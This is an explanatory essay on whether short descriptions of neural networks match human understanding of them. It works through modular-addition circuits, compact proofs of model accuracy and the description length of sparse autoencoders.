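# Short descriptions of neural networks that people cannot follow, and long ones they can

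## What description length measures and what following a description requires

A neural network is a computer program that consists mostly of numbers. An automatic procedure called training adjusts those numbers until the network does some task well, but nobody writes down how the finished network does it. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to work this out afterwards and describe it in a form people can use. Some of their descriptions are much longer than others, and this length can be measured exactly as the number of bits it takes to send the description to someone else. Researchers sometimes use length as a stand-in for human comprehension, which has no exact measure.

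### A manual, a zip file and a program without names

An ordinary compression program can turn a washing machine manual, saved as a text file, into a much smaller zip file from which anyone can recover every letter of the original. Nobody can read the zip file, because of how the program saves space. When the words "the drain hose" occur a second time, the program replaces them with an instruction to go back a certain number of characters and copy a certain number. It then gives short codes to frequent symbols and long codes to rare ones, so the codes do not begin at regular intervals, and a person who starts in the middle cannot tell where one ends.

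A good manual is full of repetition. The part is named again in every step so that each step can be read on its own, headings preview what follows, and English grammar makes many of the words predictable. Readers rely on this predictability to follow the text, but a compressor removes it. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, hold that good explanations do compress what they explain, but add that a zip file does not obviously give anyone more understanding than the original file did.

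Programs have another kind of signpost in their names and comments. A programmer might write a function called `monthlyPayment(loan, rate, months)`, with a comment on where the formula comes from. If someone deletes the comment and renames the function `f(a, b, c)`, the file gets shorter and the computer does exactly what it did before. Unzipping the manual restores its full text, but no procedure can recover the original names from this shorter file, which keeps only what the computer needs to run the program.

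### Weights, activations and mechanism

A trained network resembles the program without names. Its input is a list of numbers. Each unit in the first layer multiplies those numbers by its own *weights*, adds up the products and passes the sum through a simple function, such as one that turns negative values into zero. The results are that layer's *activations*, which are the input to the next layer. The weights stay fixed after training, while the activations change with every input. In *Mechanistic Interpretability, Variables, and the Importance of Interpretable Bases*, Olah compares the weights to a compiled program, the instructions that a processor runs, and the activations to the computer's memory during the run. Someone reverse engineering a compiled program has to work out which part of memory holds which quantity, usually without variable names.

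A neural network is in one respect harder to interpret than a compiled program. The program was first written as source code, which contained names. Training goes straight from an objective to the weights, as the talk *Looking Inside Neural Networks with Mechanistic Interpretability* points out, with nothing like source code in between. Someone interpreting a network therefore has no original names to recover and must invent them.

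A description can give the *input-output rule*, which is which output goes with which input, or the *mechanism*, which is the internal steps that lead from input to output. For example, suppose two clerks are asked for the sum of the whole numbers from 1 to 100. One adds them in turn, and the other multiplies 100 by 101 and halves the result. Both get 5,050, and they will agree for any other upper limit too, so they share an input-output rule but not a mechanism. The difference shows when someone changes the list. If 37 is removed, the first clerk can still add the numbers in turn, but the second clerk's formula no longer applies.

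Ayonrinde and Jaburi make the same distinction for explanations. An explanation has behavioural faithfulness if it gives the same outputs as the network. It has explanatory faithfulness to the extent that its intermediate steps also match the network's activations, layer by layer. A description of a mechanism has to meet this stricter standard. The list of weights meets it because the list is the network. For a model with a hundred billion weights at 16 bits each, that list takes 1.6 trillion bits to send, and the person who receives it knows every part of the network but understands very little. Ayonrinde and Jaburi call this the strange paradox of interpretability.

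### Counting bits

Suppose a sender wants to give a receiver an exact copy of something, such as a text, a table or a network. They agree beforehand on a *decoder*, which turns the sender's message back into the original. A decoder can be an unzip program, a programming language, or the knowledge of English that lets a person act on a sentence. The *description length* is the number of bits in the message. It does not include the decoder, so a different decoder can give a very different length. It does not measure meaning either. Grünwald and Vitányi (2004), in *Shannon Information and Kolmogorov Complexity*, quote Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, who wrote that the "semantic aspects of communication are irrelevant to the engineering problem".

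For example, suppose a device has six on-off inputs and one on-off output. The inputs allow 64 settings, so the full input-output rule is a table of 64 rows, and sending it row by row takes 64 bits, one per row. The output equals the third input in all but three rows. The sender and receiver have agreed on a menu of 16 simple rules: always on, always off, copy one of the six inputs, reverse one of the six inputs, on when an odd number of inputs are on, and on when at least four are. Naming a rule from the menu takes 4 bits. The sender then uses 6 bits to state the number of exceptions (enough for any count from 0 to 63) and 6 bits to give the row number of each, or 18 bits for all three. The total is 4 + 6 + 18 = 28 bits, and the receiver can rebuild the table without error.

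This is a *two-part code*. One part describes a model M and has length L(M). The other describes the data D for a receiver who already has the model, and its length is L(D given M); in the example it covers the exceptions. The *minimum description length* principle, MDL for short, is to prefer the model for which the sum is smallest:

L(M) + L(D given M)

The sum penalizes models that are too crude or too elaborate. "Always off" takes the same 4 bits to name as "copy the third input", but it is wrong in about thirty rows, and listing those exceptions takes some 180 bits. For an elaborate model, suppose the two parties agreed on a menu of about a billion rules (2 to the power 30), one of which fits all 64 rows. Naming that rule takes 30 bits and reporting zero exceptions takes another 6, for a total of 36, which is more than the simple rule with three corrections takes. Grünwald makes the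 same point with curves in *A Tutorial Introduction to the Minimum Description Length Principle*. A complicated enough polynomial passes exactly through any set of points, but it typically does badly on new points from the same source.

The description can be shorter than 28 bits. The order of the three exceptions carries no information, and there are only 41,664 ways to choose 3 rows out of 64. If the sender and receiver number those choices in advance, the sender can transmit one 16-bit number instead of three row numbers that take 18 bits in total. This saves 2 bits, but a reader must then work through the numbering scheme to recover the row numbers before looking them up in the table.

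Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026) note in *Does Compression Imply Generalization?* that two-part codes are generally not the shortest available. They study a code that sends no model. Both parties start with the same untrained network, training procedure and inputs, such as a set of pictures. The sender transmits the correct labels in blocks, encoding each block using the network trained on the earlier blocks. The receiver trains an identical network on the labels received so far. At the end, the receiver has all the labels and can reproduce the final network without having received any of its weights. The transmitted bits must contain the information about the network, but no part of the message describes it.

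In most of machine learning, the data D are observations and the model M is a network, but in interpretability D is the network and M is an explanation of it. In *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability*, Gauderis, Dooms and colleagues (2026) therefore treat L(M) as the complexity of the explanation and L(D given M) as how much correction the explanation needs to match the network. Because a network is available in full, whereas observations are noisy, they first fix how faithful an explanation has to be and then look for the least complex one that qualifies, rather than simply minimising the sum of the two terms.

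### The shortest program, and why it looks like noise

If the decoder is a general-purpose programming language, the shortest description of an object is the shortest program that produces it and then stops. The length of that program is the object's *Kolmogorov complexity*. Grünwald compares three strings of 10,000 bits. The first is 0001 repeated 2,500 times, which a single line of code can print. The second comes from tosses of a fair coin, and its shortest program almost certainly contains the whole string and just prints it. The third has four times as many 0s as 1s but no other pattern, and it compresses to about 7,200 bits.

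Changing the programming language changes Kolmogorov complexity by at most a constant that does not depend on the object. The constant hardly matters for very long strings, but for short strings it can determine which of two descriptions is shorter. No general method can find the shortest program, because ruling out the shorter ones would require running them all, and some never stop, with no sure way to tell which. Any description length that a researcher reports for a real network is therefore an upper bound, and a shorter description may exist.

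A fully compressed string has to look random, because any remaining pattern could be used to shorten it further. Real compressors fall short of this. Chang, Fang and colleagues (2010), in *Randomness Testing of Compressed Data*, ran eight of them on the same collection of files and put the output through a standard suite of 15 randomness tests. Output from all eight failed the suite. Huffman coding, a simple method, reduced the collection to about 126 million bytes, and its output passed none of the tests. The strongest compressor, WinRK, reduced it to 41 million bytes, and its output passed four. *Second order asymptotics in fixed-length source coding and intrinsic randomness* describes the belief that well-compressed data approach uniform random bits as "folklore". In theory, the belief holds under a lenient measure of distance but fails under stricter ones.

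Data can look random and still be compressible. *Randomness* gives the example of pi, whose digits look random even though a short program can produce them forever. So a table of weights that looks like noise may still have a simple mechanism behind it, and a person could not tell by looking at the table.

### Checking, carrying out and predicting

"I can follow this" may mean several things, and a description can allow one of them without the others.

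Following a description may mean *checking* it, that is, deciding whether it is correct. Schankin, Berger and colleagues (2018), in *Descriptive Compound Identifier Names Improve Source Code Comprehension*, asked 88 Java developers to find a mistake that let a 27-line program run but made it do the wrong thing. Some versions used short names such as `capitalize(input)`, and others used long ones such as `capitalizeFirstLetter(notConverted)`. Developers found the mistake about 14% faster with the long names. The benefit was clear only for more experienced developers, and it vanished when the mistake was a missing bracket or semicolon, which a person can spot without knowing what the program is for. Hofmeister, Siegmund and Holt, in *Influence of Identifier Length and Semantics on the Comprehensibility of Source Code*, had likewise found that people detect defects faster with whole words than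 with abbreviations or single letters. In these experiments the longer description was easier to check. Much checking needs no comprehension, since a computer can run a description and a network on the same inputs and compare the results.

Following a description may mean carrying out its steps by hand. Nguyen, Le and colleagues (2026), in *The Effect of Code Obfuscation on Human Program Comprehension*, gave 50 computer science students pencil, paper and short functions, and asked what each function would return for a given input. On the original code, the students took 140 seconds on average and got about 40% right. They took roughly a minute longer on altered versions, including those that only replaced the variable names with meaningless ones. With meaningless names, accuracy fell from 43% to 21% in JavaScript but rose from 38% to 53% in Python, perhaps because students guessed from the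 original Python names but had to trace the code when the names were meaningless. Each of those percentages comes from about 50 to 70 answers, so the opposite directions may be partly chance, and the extra minute is the more reliable finding.

Following a description may also mean being able to *predict* what happens when something changes. Anyone can look up the device's outputs in the 64-row table, but the table doesn't show what the device will do if a wire inside it breaks. *Interpretability as Compression* (Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey, 2024) argues that this kind of prediction requires parts that people can understand separately. In the paper, these parts are *features*, directions in a network's activations that each stand for one thing. If the features are separate, a person who changes one can foresee the effect without consulting the rest. If they are entangled, the person has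 to keep track of combinations, and a thousand features make 499,500 pairs. People need this ability to predict for most of the purposes they want a description of a network for, such as repairing it or anticipating how it will fail.

The feeling of having understood is separate from all of these. Ayonrinde and Jaburi warn of just-so stories that give an illusion of understanding. When Nguyen and colleagues replaced the names with plausible but misleading ones, the students' wrong answers came faster than their right ones, as one would expect if some students trusted the names and did not look further. This only hints at such an illusion, because speed is not the same as confidence. But it is reason enough to judge comprehension by what readers can do with a description rather than by how clear they say it is.

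### Short or long, followable or opaque

A description is short or long compared with other descriptions of the same thing. It is *opaque* if it is correct and complete but its human readers cannot follow it. Length and opacity combine in four familiar ways.

| | People can follow it | Opaque |
|---|---|---|
| **Short** | "Print 0001, 2,500 times" | The manual as a zip file |
| **Long** | The manual as text; a program with full names and comments | The list of all the weights in a large network |

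Bits are an unreliable measure of comprehension because a description can be short but hard to follow, like the zip file, or long but easy to follow, like the manual. Some descriptions of networks may be like the manual. An article in the Transformer Circuits Thread, an online venue for interpretability research, rewrites a small language model as direct connections between features. The rewritten version has more useful connections than the original had weights, but the article raises the possibility that it is still easier to interpret.

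All four combinations exist, but how faithful descriptions of real networks fall among them is an open question. In particular, the shortest faithful description may or may not tend to be the one people follow best. The case that it does is serious, and stronger than the slogan that comprehension is compression. Compression works by finding regularities, and Gauderis and colleagues build on the conjecture that the regularities a network exploits are often the concepts people use for the same task. They point to several methods in which compressing a network produced parts that people could interpret.

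They also allow that compression can go wrong by producing parts that are mathematically simple but unfamiliar to the reader. They therefore count *interpretation cost* separately, as the effort of connecting the parts of a description to concepts the reader already has. By their account, a shorter description of the network's structure is an improvement only if the reduction in length is at least as large as the increase in interpretation cost. A computer can calculate the reduction from the network alone, but the increase varies with the reader's goals and prior knowledge.

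## One small network described in several ways

Addition modulo 113 works like addition on a clock with 113 hours, numbered from 0 to 112. Fifty hours after 100, the hand points to 37, because 150 − 113 = 37. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a small network on this task and then worked out how it arrives at its answers. The network is a one-layer transformer, a small version of the kind of network behind current language models. For each pair of numbers, it scores all 113 possible answers, and the one with the highest score is its answer.

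This network has several quite different descriptions, ranging from 72 bits to about 7 million. The lengths below are rough estimates based on the size of the network and its data, since Nanda and colleagues do not count bits.

### The table, the rule and the weights

There are 113 × 113 = 12,769 pairs of inputs, so a full table of the network's answers has 12,769 entries. Each entry is one of 113 numbers and takes about 6.8 bits (log2 113), so the whole table takes about 87,000 bits. Anyone can look up an answer in the table, but it shows only which output the network gives for each pair of inputs.

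The same rule can be written in the programming language Python as `(a+b)%113`, which is nine characters, or 72 bits for a receiver who has Python. The network's accuracy on pairs outside its training data ends up near 100%, and any remaining mistake would add about 20 bits to specify the pair and the wrong answer. A person can apply this rule mentally and check the network against it. But the rule describes a calculator, or someone counting round a dial, equally well, so it doesn't show what would happen if an engineer deleted part of the network.

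The list of weights does contain the mechanism. The layer sizes given in the paper imply about 227,000 weights, or 7.3 million bits at 32 bits each. That is more than 80 times the length of the table, so most of those bits must encode something other than the answers. They record which of many possible methods of addition this network learned, along with a lot of detail that doesn't affect any answer. A computer can run the list, and a researcher can change a weight and see what happens.

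### The training recipe

Nanda and colleagues started with random weights and showed the network 30% of the pairs with their correct answers. After each of 40,000 passes over these pairs, an algorithm adjusted all the weights slightly to reduce the errors. It also shrank every weight a little, which is called weight decay.

Sending the network in this form means sending the code, the data and the random seed, a number that determines every "random" choice the computer makes. The data add almost nothing to the length of the message, because the one-line rule generates them and the seed picks the 30%. A hundred lines of code at 40 characters a line come to 32,000 bits. A receiver with the same software, and hardware that rounds numbers the same way, can rebuild all 227,000 weights exactly.

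The recipe therefore describes the network completely, in less than half the bits of the table and less than a two-hundredth of the bits in the list of weights. Yet a programmer who understands every line of the recipe cannot say how the finished network adds. In *What does it mean to understand a neural network?*, Lillicrap and Kording (2019) made this point about much larger networks. Fewer than 100 lines of code can define a network that learns to recognise objects, and students who are taught such code understand it. But the trained network has millions of weights, and Lillicrap and Kording know nobody who feels they grasp how it tells a cat from a dog.

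They value the recipe because people can change it and get useful variants. Nanda and colleagues also changed theirs, and found that without weight decay or some similar pressure, their network never learned to handle pairs it had not seen. The recipe is the right description for findings about training like these, but a poor one for questions about a particular finished network. Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Modular addition without black-boxes*, trained 151 networks on a close relative of the task, changing only the seed. The networks ended up with different internal frequencies (explained below), spread roughly evenly over the possible values. The seed determines the frequencies, but the only known way to find them is to run the training and inspect the resulting network.

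Lillicrap and Kording also suspect that the mechanisms of many trained networks have no compact description. They point out that three rules are enough for unbeatable tic-tac-toe, but nobody has written a short set of rules for playing Go at the highest level. Much of what a network learns about the world is particular facts that no formula generates, such as that balloons are made of rubber or foil and that clowns often hold them. The modulo-113 network is an unusually favourable case because one line of Python can produce the data it learned from. Finding a short description of it is therefore weak evidence that one exists for networks that learned from photographs or web pages.

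### Five frequencies

Nanda and colleagues provided such an account. They found that the network places numbers on circles. Each circle is like a dial with 113 marks and has a *frequency*, a whole number k. The number a goes to mark k × a, counting round the dial as many times as necessary. At frequency 14, the number 100 lands on mark 44, because 1,400 marks make 12 full turns and 44 more marks. The number 50 lands on mark 22. Adding the two rotations leads to mark 66, which is also where 37 lands.

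The network holds each position as a pair of coordinates, cos(wa) and sin(wa), where w = 2πk/113 is the angle for one step at that frequency. To add two rotations it combines the coordinates according to two identities from school trigonometry:

cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb)

sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa) cos(wb) + cos(wa) sin(wb)

The network's last layers then give each candidate answer c the score cos(w(a + b − c)), which is 1 if c matches the target and less than 1 otherwise.

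A single frequency would barely separate the correct answer, 37, from some wrong ones. At frequency 14, the wrong answer 45 lands on mark 65, next to the target, and scores 0.998, while 37 scores 1. The network uses five frequencies (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52) and adds up the scores. If all five count equally, 37 gets a total of 5 and 45 gets about 1.4, partly because 45 lands almost opposite the target at frequency 35.

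With its formulas, this account takes perhaps 1,000 characters, or 8,000 bits, of which the five frequencies take up 30 bits. Specifying where the sines and cosines are in the actual network adds about 164,000 bits, because they correspond to ten directions in the activations of a middle layer of 512 neurons, and each direction is a list of 512 numbers. Even then the account doesn't reproduce the weights, so a two-part code that used it as the model would still need a correction for nearly every weight.

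The account is approximate, but Nanda and colleagues found good evidence that it is faithful by altering the network. Removing any one of the five frequencies from the scores greatly increased the network's loss, a measure of its error. Keeping the five and removing everything else reduced the loss by 70%. When they deleted only the ten directions from the middle layer, the network did worse than if it had given every answer the same probability. The account fits individual neurons less well, since only 433 of the 512 closely follow a single frequency.

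This account lets a person predict which deletions will damage the network. Nanda and colleagues also used it to study training. For thousands of passes, the network got its training pairs right and most other pairs wrong. Then it abruptly improved on the others, a pattern called grokking. They tracked the five frequencies through saved copies of the network and found that the circular mechanism grew from about pass 1,400 to pass 9,400, while accuracy on unseen pairs was still low. Accuracy jumped afterwards, as weight decay removed what remained of the memorised answers.

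*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, still treats work on grokking as the most complete demonstration of this kind of measurement. It also notes that researchers usually have to understand the finished mechanism before they can look back at how it formed. Nanda and colleagues could explain the jump but had no general way to predict when one would happen.

| Description | Rough length in bits | What it gives | What a person can do with it |
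|---|---|---|---|
| One-line rule | 72 | Rule only | Work out any answer mentally |
| Five-frequency account | 8,000, plus 164,000 to locate it in the neurons | Mechanism, approximately | Predict which deletions do damage |
| Training recipe | 32,000 | Exact weights, but only after a training run | Rebuild the network or train variants |
| Table of answers | 87,000 | Rule only | Look up any answer |
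| List of weights | 7.3 million | Mechanism in full | Run and alter the network on a computer |

The training recipe is the shortest exact description of the weights in this table, but a reader would learn nothing about circles from it. For short descriptions to go with understanding of the mechanism, we would have to either exclude the recipe or measure the length of something other than a description of the weights.

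### Proofs as compressed explanations

Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, measured the length of a proof. They trained 151 small transformers to output the largest of four whole numbers between 0 and 63, a task even simpler than modular addition. The networks averaged 99.92% accuracy. The researchers wrote 102 strategies for proving that a network's accuracy is at least some figure, then checked their technique on another 604 networks that took the maximum of longer or shorter lists.

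Each proof consists of a program that reads the weights and calculates a lower bound on the accuracy, and a mathematical argument that this bound never exceeds the true accuracy, whatever the weights are. Gross and colleagues measure a proof's length by the length of the program's *trace*, the record of every operation it performs when it runs. They judge the bound by how close it comes to the true accuracy.

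The longest proof tries all 16.8 million possible inputs, which takes about 140 trillion operations and gives the exact accuracy. A proof with no operations guarantees only that the accuracy is at least 0%. Proofs that check some of the inputs fall on a line between those two, and the researchers wanted to know whether understanding the mechanism would lead to a better proof than these.

The networks give more weight to larger numbers (about 3.4 times more for each step up in size) and copy the number with the most weight to the output. A proof can therefore check only lists with at most three different values, which are the largest number, the last number and one other. If the network is right on every such list that can be made from the values in a list with more different values, it is right on that list too. This proof guarantees an accuracy of 95% and takes about 34 million operations,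 while trying every possible list would take about four million times as many.

Even shorter proofs group together the values of the third number that are well below the largest number and assume the worst case for the whole group, instead of checking each value separately. The best of these proofs takes about 2 million operations and guarantees only 70%. Without one of the researchers' tricks for combining error terms, the guarantee drops to 35%. Some of the shorter proofs also treat the networks' preference for larger numbers as depending only on the number's size. This is only approximately true, so the proof has to assume the worst about the remainder. The best proof with this approximation takes about 4 million operations and guarantees 67.5%, and some variants guarantee practically nothing. On the whole, shorter proofs gave looser bounds. Among proofs that used the approximation, the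 bound was tighter for networks that it fit more closely.

Gross and colleagues conclude that shorter proofs "seem to require and provide more mechanistic understanding". The case for "require" is good, since they could not have skipped most of the inputs without knowing what the network does with them. They also measure understanding by counting the free numbers someone would still need to fill in the network's behaviour after granting the structure that the proof assumes. Checking every input leaves about a billion, the 34-million-operation proof leaves about 16,000, and the shortest proofs leave between 4,000 and 8,000.

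This count has weaknesses as evidence about comprehension. A proof that assumes more structure has fewer cases to check, so the link between the count and the proof's length is partly built in. The link also fails among the shortest proofs, where some leave about half as many free numbers as others but take twice as many operations. More importantly, the count describes only the proof. No readers took part in the study, so it did not compare what people could do with a long proof and with a short one.

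The evidence on whether the proofs provide understanding comes from the people who wrote them. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* reports that the proofs led to no qualitatively new insights about these networks, which the researchers had already interpreted by other means. The companion post of the same name makes the stronger claim that a more compact proof of the same bound "necessarily" encodes more understanding. A proof could encode more understanding without a reader gaining more from it.

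In a podcast interview with Filan (2025), *40 - Jason Gross on Compact Proofs and Interpretability*, Gross said that essentially all of a proof deals with error terms rather than explaining the network's core mechanism. The calculation for the idealised network takes few operations, and nearly all the operations go into showing that the real network is close enough to the ideal. Two networks with the same mechanism could therefore have proofs of very different lengths because one is messier.

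The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which funded the study, accepts the link between short proofs and good explanations. But in *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting*, ARC calls proof too strict a standard for large networks, because a proof must bound the worst-case effect of even harmless noise in the weights. ARC proposes scoring explanations by how much surprise they leave.

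### The part that had remained a black box

The modular-addition networks offer better evidence that looking for a short proof can teach researchers something. Nanda and colleagues had shown that the middle layer of their network receives the positions of a and b and outputs the position of a + b, but they had not shown how. Each neuron in the layer only adds up its inputs and turns negative totals into zero, and it is not obvious how 512 such neurons carry out a trigonometric identity. The best available description of the step was a list of its output for every possible input.

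Yip and colleagues set out to replace that list with a description that can be checked in only about as many operations as the layer has weights. They worked on a variant that adds modulo 59 and gives the two inputs fixed, equal weight. It averages the positions of a and b on the circle, which gives a point at the angle halfway between them. The middle layer then has to double that angle to get the position of a + b.

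They found that each neuron has its own angle, and that these angles are spread around the circle. A neuron is active when the halfway point lies within a quarter turn of the neuron's angle, and it then raises the scores of the answers at twice that angle. Contributions from neurons on either side of the halfway point balance out, and the total is largest for the answer at exactly twice the halfway point's angle.

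Adding up the neurons is much like estimating the area under a curve from a row of narrow rectangles, with one rectangle per neuron. For infinitely many neurons the area has an exact value. If φ is a neuron's angle, k now includes the factor 2π/59, and ReLU stands for turning negative values into zero, then

∫ ReLU[cos(k(a + b)/2 + φ)] cos(kc + 2φ) dφ = (2/3) cos(k(a + b − c))

where φ runs once round the circle. The right-hand side is the score from the five-frequency account, reduced by a constant factor. One line of calculus thus takes the place of a list of 59 × 59 = 3,481 cases, provided that a finite number of neurons comes close enough to the infinite ideal.

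The proof establishes this only loosely. By trying every input, Yip and colleagues measured the approximation's actual error at 3% to 5%, depending on the frequency. Their fast method could guarantee only that the error is at most 48% to 70%. They attribute the gap to not understanding why the rectangles' overshoots and undershoots largely cancel, and they have no quick way to show that these errors must cancel. Gross, who also worked on this study, told Filan that this was typical. Whenever a proof could not be made shorter, a closer look turned up a point that Gross had only thought was clear.

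Averaging works badly when a and b lie on opposite sides of the circle, because their midpoint falls near the centre and has hardly any angle to double. The scores should be weak for such pairs, but in the trained networks they were stronger than this method predicts. Looking more closely, Yip and colleagues found that most neurons also carry a fainter wave at twice their main frequency, which explains the difference because it adds to the correct score in exactly those cases.

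In this study, trying to shorten a proof did lead to new understanding, at least for the researchers who tried. The result does not automatically apply to the modulo-113 network, which does not give its inputs fixed weights. The researchers calculated their bounds for the 100 of the 151 networks of the new kind in which every neuron had the same main frequency at its input and its output.

Later work has adopted the method but has not tested it on readers. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) presents it as a way to grade explanations that researchers have found by other means, using the bound to measure accuracy and the resources the proof requires to measure simplicity. *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026) applies the idea to crosscoders, tools that automatically extract features spanning several layers of a network. It says the main obstacle to using the method on larger models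 is the difficulty of writing the proofs, which researchers have so far done by hand, and it leaves a formal proof for its own case to future work.

### The length of the weights or the length of the trace

The interpretability researcher Lucius Bushnaq questioned whether length deserves this much attention in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform* on the forum LessWrong. Many people in the field talk about a trade-off between the completeness and length of an explanation of a network. Bushnaq compared this to worrying about the length of the blueprint for a Toyota Corolla. A 17th-century scholar who wondered how the car can move would want "a basic understanding of combustion engines", not a description of every plate and cable. For language models, Bushnaq would like a sketch of a program that could talk and that a person could write without any training procedure.

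One of the researchers behind the compact proofs replied that this was "the wrong 'length'", because what should be compressed is the trace of the network running on every input in its training data, not the list of weights. On this view, a frame-by-frame account of the moving car would eventually convince the scholar, given some knowledge of sparks and petrol. The only remaining difficulty would be holding the whole account in mind.

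How length is measured makes a large difference for the modulo-113 network. Running it on all 12,769 pairs takes very roughly 2.9 billion multiplications, since each pair passes through most of the 227,000 weights. Gross told Filan that a good explanation should reduce the computation a proof needs from the number of inputs times the number of weights to something like their sum, which here would be about 240,000. The training recipe is short in bits but needs the most computation of all, because it makes 40,000 passes over some 3,800 pairs, or about 12,000 times as many runs of the network as the complete table of answers. Counting the trace therefore rules out the recipe, as one would hope.

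One of two further reasons Gross gave Filan for preferring the trace was that a very short description of a network can leave out how it works. For example, "it computes the maximum" describes a network that finds the largest number perfectly, but doesn't explain how the network finds it. This is a good objection to describing only the input-output rule, but a weaker one to counting the bits in a description of the weights, because nobody can recover the weights from "it computes the maximum".

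The other, stronger reason is that researchers can rewrite a network in a wider form, with many more units of which only a few are active at a time. This makes the list of weights longer but the trace for any one input shorter. If people find the wider form easier to follow, as many interpretability researchers hope, then the length of the trace reflects how hard a network is to follow better than the length of the weights does.

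Others who replied to Bushnaq doubted that the sketch exists. One guessed that any short program for talking would be disappointing, but that a tremendously complex account might be illuminating to someone who could take it all in. Another suspected that language models are huge collections of rules of thumb, with exceptions such as modular arithmetic, where training can find an elegant algorithm.

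Part of the disagreement comes from two different questions, which Gross separated in the interview. The first is how it is possible to compute the answer at all, and the second is how this particular network comes to compute it that way. Bushnaq was asking the first question about language models. For modular addition, the five-frequency account answers the first question in about a page. Nearly all of a proof's length goes toward answering the second.

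The trace is also an odd stand-in for what a person has to follow, because no person reads it. A reader of a compact proof studies the mathematical argument and perhaps the program, while a computer runs the millions of operations. Gross and colleagues print the arguments in their paper but none of the traces. They leave the argument's length out of their measure because it is tiny compared with the number of weights.

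## Methods that search for the shortest description of a network

Writing compact proofs by hand is slow, but researchers have also built methods that find short descriptions automatically. Each method fixes a format for the description, assigns a penalty to its parts, and uses training to reduce the total penalty. Sparse autoencoders describe a network's activations this way, and parameter decomposition describes its weights.

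### A sparse autoencoder as a code

GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI, reads text as *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words. At each layer, its smallest version represents a token as a list of 768 activations. Researchers train a second network, called a *sparse autoencoder*, to rewrite these lists using a dictionary of features, each of which is also a list of 768 numbers. For each token, the autoencoder's encoder selects a few features and gives each a strength. Its decoder multiplies the selected features by their strengths and adds them up to approximate the original activations.

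Ayonrinde and colleagues treat this as a two-part code. A sender who wants to pass on the activations for a long text sends the decoder once, then sends the selected features and their strengths for each token. Suppose the dictionary has D features, of which L0 are active on a token. Naming one feature out of D takes log2 D bits, and giving its strength takes B bits, where B depends on how finely the sender rounds. Inactive features cost nothing, so the description length DL for one token is at most

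DL ≤ L0(B + log2 D)

This is an upper bound, because the sender could again save bits by leaving out the order or by giving common features shorter names than rare ones.

A larger dictionary usually allows fewer active features for the same accuracy, but naming each one takes more bits. One openly available autoencoder for GPT-2 has 25,000 features, and about 65 are active on each token. With 7 bits for each feature's strength and 14.6 to name it, the bound is 65 × (7 + 14.6) = 1,405 bits per token. Doubling the dictionary would add one bit per active feature, so it would shorten the description only if at least three fewer features were active on each token.

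Ayonrinde and colleagues compare this with two extremes. One sends all 768 activations at 7 bits each, which takes 5,376 bits. The other uses a dictionary with an entry for every possible input of 128 tokens, so only one entry is active for any input. GPT-2 has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, so naming the entry takes 128 × log2 50,257, or about 1,999 bits. They give the total as 13,993 bits, which is 7 × 1,999, but their own bound adds the two numbers, which gives 2,006 bits. The ordinary autoencoder still gives the shortest description of the three. But the giant dictionary now takes less than half as many bits as the raw activations, when the published figure had it taking more than twice as many.

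The better reason to reject the giant dictionary is the number of bits needed to send it, which these figures leave out. The ordinary dictionary takes about 307 million bits at 16 bits per number, and a saving of nearly 4,000 bits per token makes up for that after about 77,000 tokens. The number of entries in the giant dictionary is 602 digits long. Even a dictionary with one entry for each token in a billion-token text would be too long to be worth sending. Naming an entry would take only 30 bits, but the dictionary would contain all the activations in full.

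The autoencoder's description is also only approximate. It accounts for 93% of the variance in the activations, while the other two lose nothing beyond rounding. To be exact, it would need a correction for each activation. Errors with 7% of the variance are roughly a quarter of the size of the activations, so each correction would take about two bits fewer than the activation itself. Over 768 activations that saves about 1,500 bits, hardly more than the 1,405 bits in the autoencoder's message. The autoencoder therefore gives a much shorter description only if the last 7% can be left out.

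### Strokes, fragments and whole digits

In an experiment, Ayonrinde and colleagues avoided this problem by fixing the error in advance. They trained autoencoders directly on MNIST, a standard collection of small pictures of handwritten digits. They varied the dictionary size and the number of active features, but compared only settings that reproduced new pictures equally well. They rounded the strengths as coarsely as the permitted error allowed, to about 5 bits each, and calculated the description length from how often each feature took each value.

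The densest autoencoders, with small dictionaries and many active features, learned dots and small fragments. Their descriptions were long because they had to give the strengths of so many active features. The sparsest autoencoders learned features that looked almost like whole digits from the collection, and their descriptions were long because naming one entry in a huge dictionary takes many bits. The shortest descriptions came from autoencoders in between, whose features looked like pen strokes that several digits share.

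This is a good example of compression producing parts that people recognise. A 4 and a 9 can share a stroke, and reusing it saves bits for the same reason that it helps someone learning to write. But the researchers judged the features by eye, and the autoencoders described pictures rather than the inside of a network. Ayonrinde and colleagues suggest replacing human ratings, which are expensive and subjective, with description length. Someone would first have to show that description length agrees with human ratings, and Ayonrinde and colleagues report no ratings.

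### When sparsity and description length disagree

Researchers usually train autoencoders for sparsity, meaning few active features, and often treat sparsity as a stand-in for interpretability. Ayonrinde and colleagues use a toy case to show how this can go wrong. For example, suppose 10% of tokens are in French and 10% are about cooking, independently of each other, so 1% are both. An autoencoder with one feature for each topic activates both on a French recipe and averages 0.2 active features per token.

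The autoencoder could instead have three features that never occur together: French but not cooking, cooking but not French, and French cooking. The recipe then needs one feature instead of two, and the average falls to 0.19. This is called *feature splitting*. In this toy case it always lowers the number of active features, so training for sparsity alone always favours it. Ayonrinde and colleagues mention an earlier autoencoder that learned dozens of features for the letter P in different contexts.

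Description length gives a different answer. If a feature is on with probability p, reporting whether it is on takes an average of

H(p) = −p log2 p − (1 − p) log2(1 − p)

bits per token. Over 1,000 tokens, the two plain features take 938 bits and the three split features take 954, so the shorter code keeps French and cooking separate. If 8% of tokens are both, the plain features still take 938 bits, but the split ones take only 685. The shorter code then has a feature for French cooking.

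The rule is sensible because a combination that comes up constantly is worth naming. It depends only on frequencies a researcher can measure. But Ayonrinde and colleagues did not test whether readers begin to prefer the combined feature at the point where it starts to make the description shorter.

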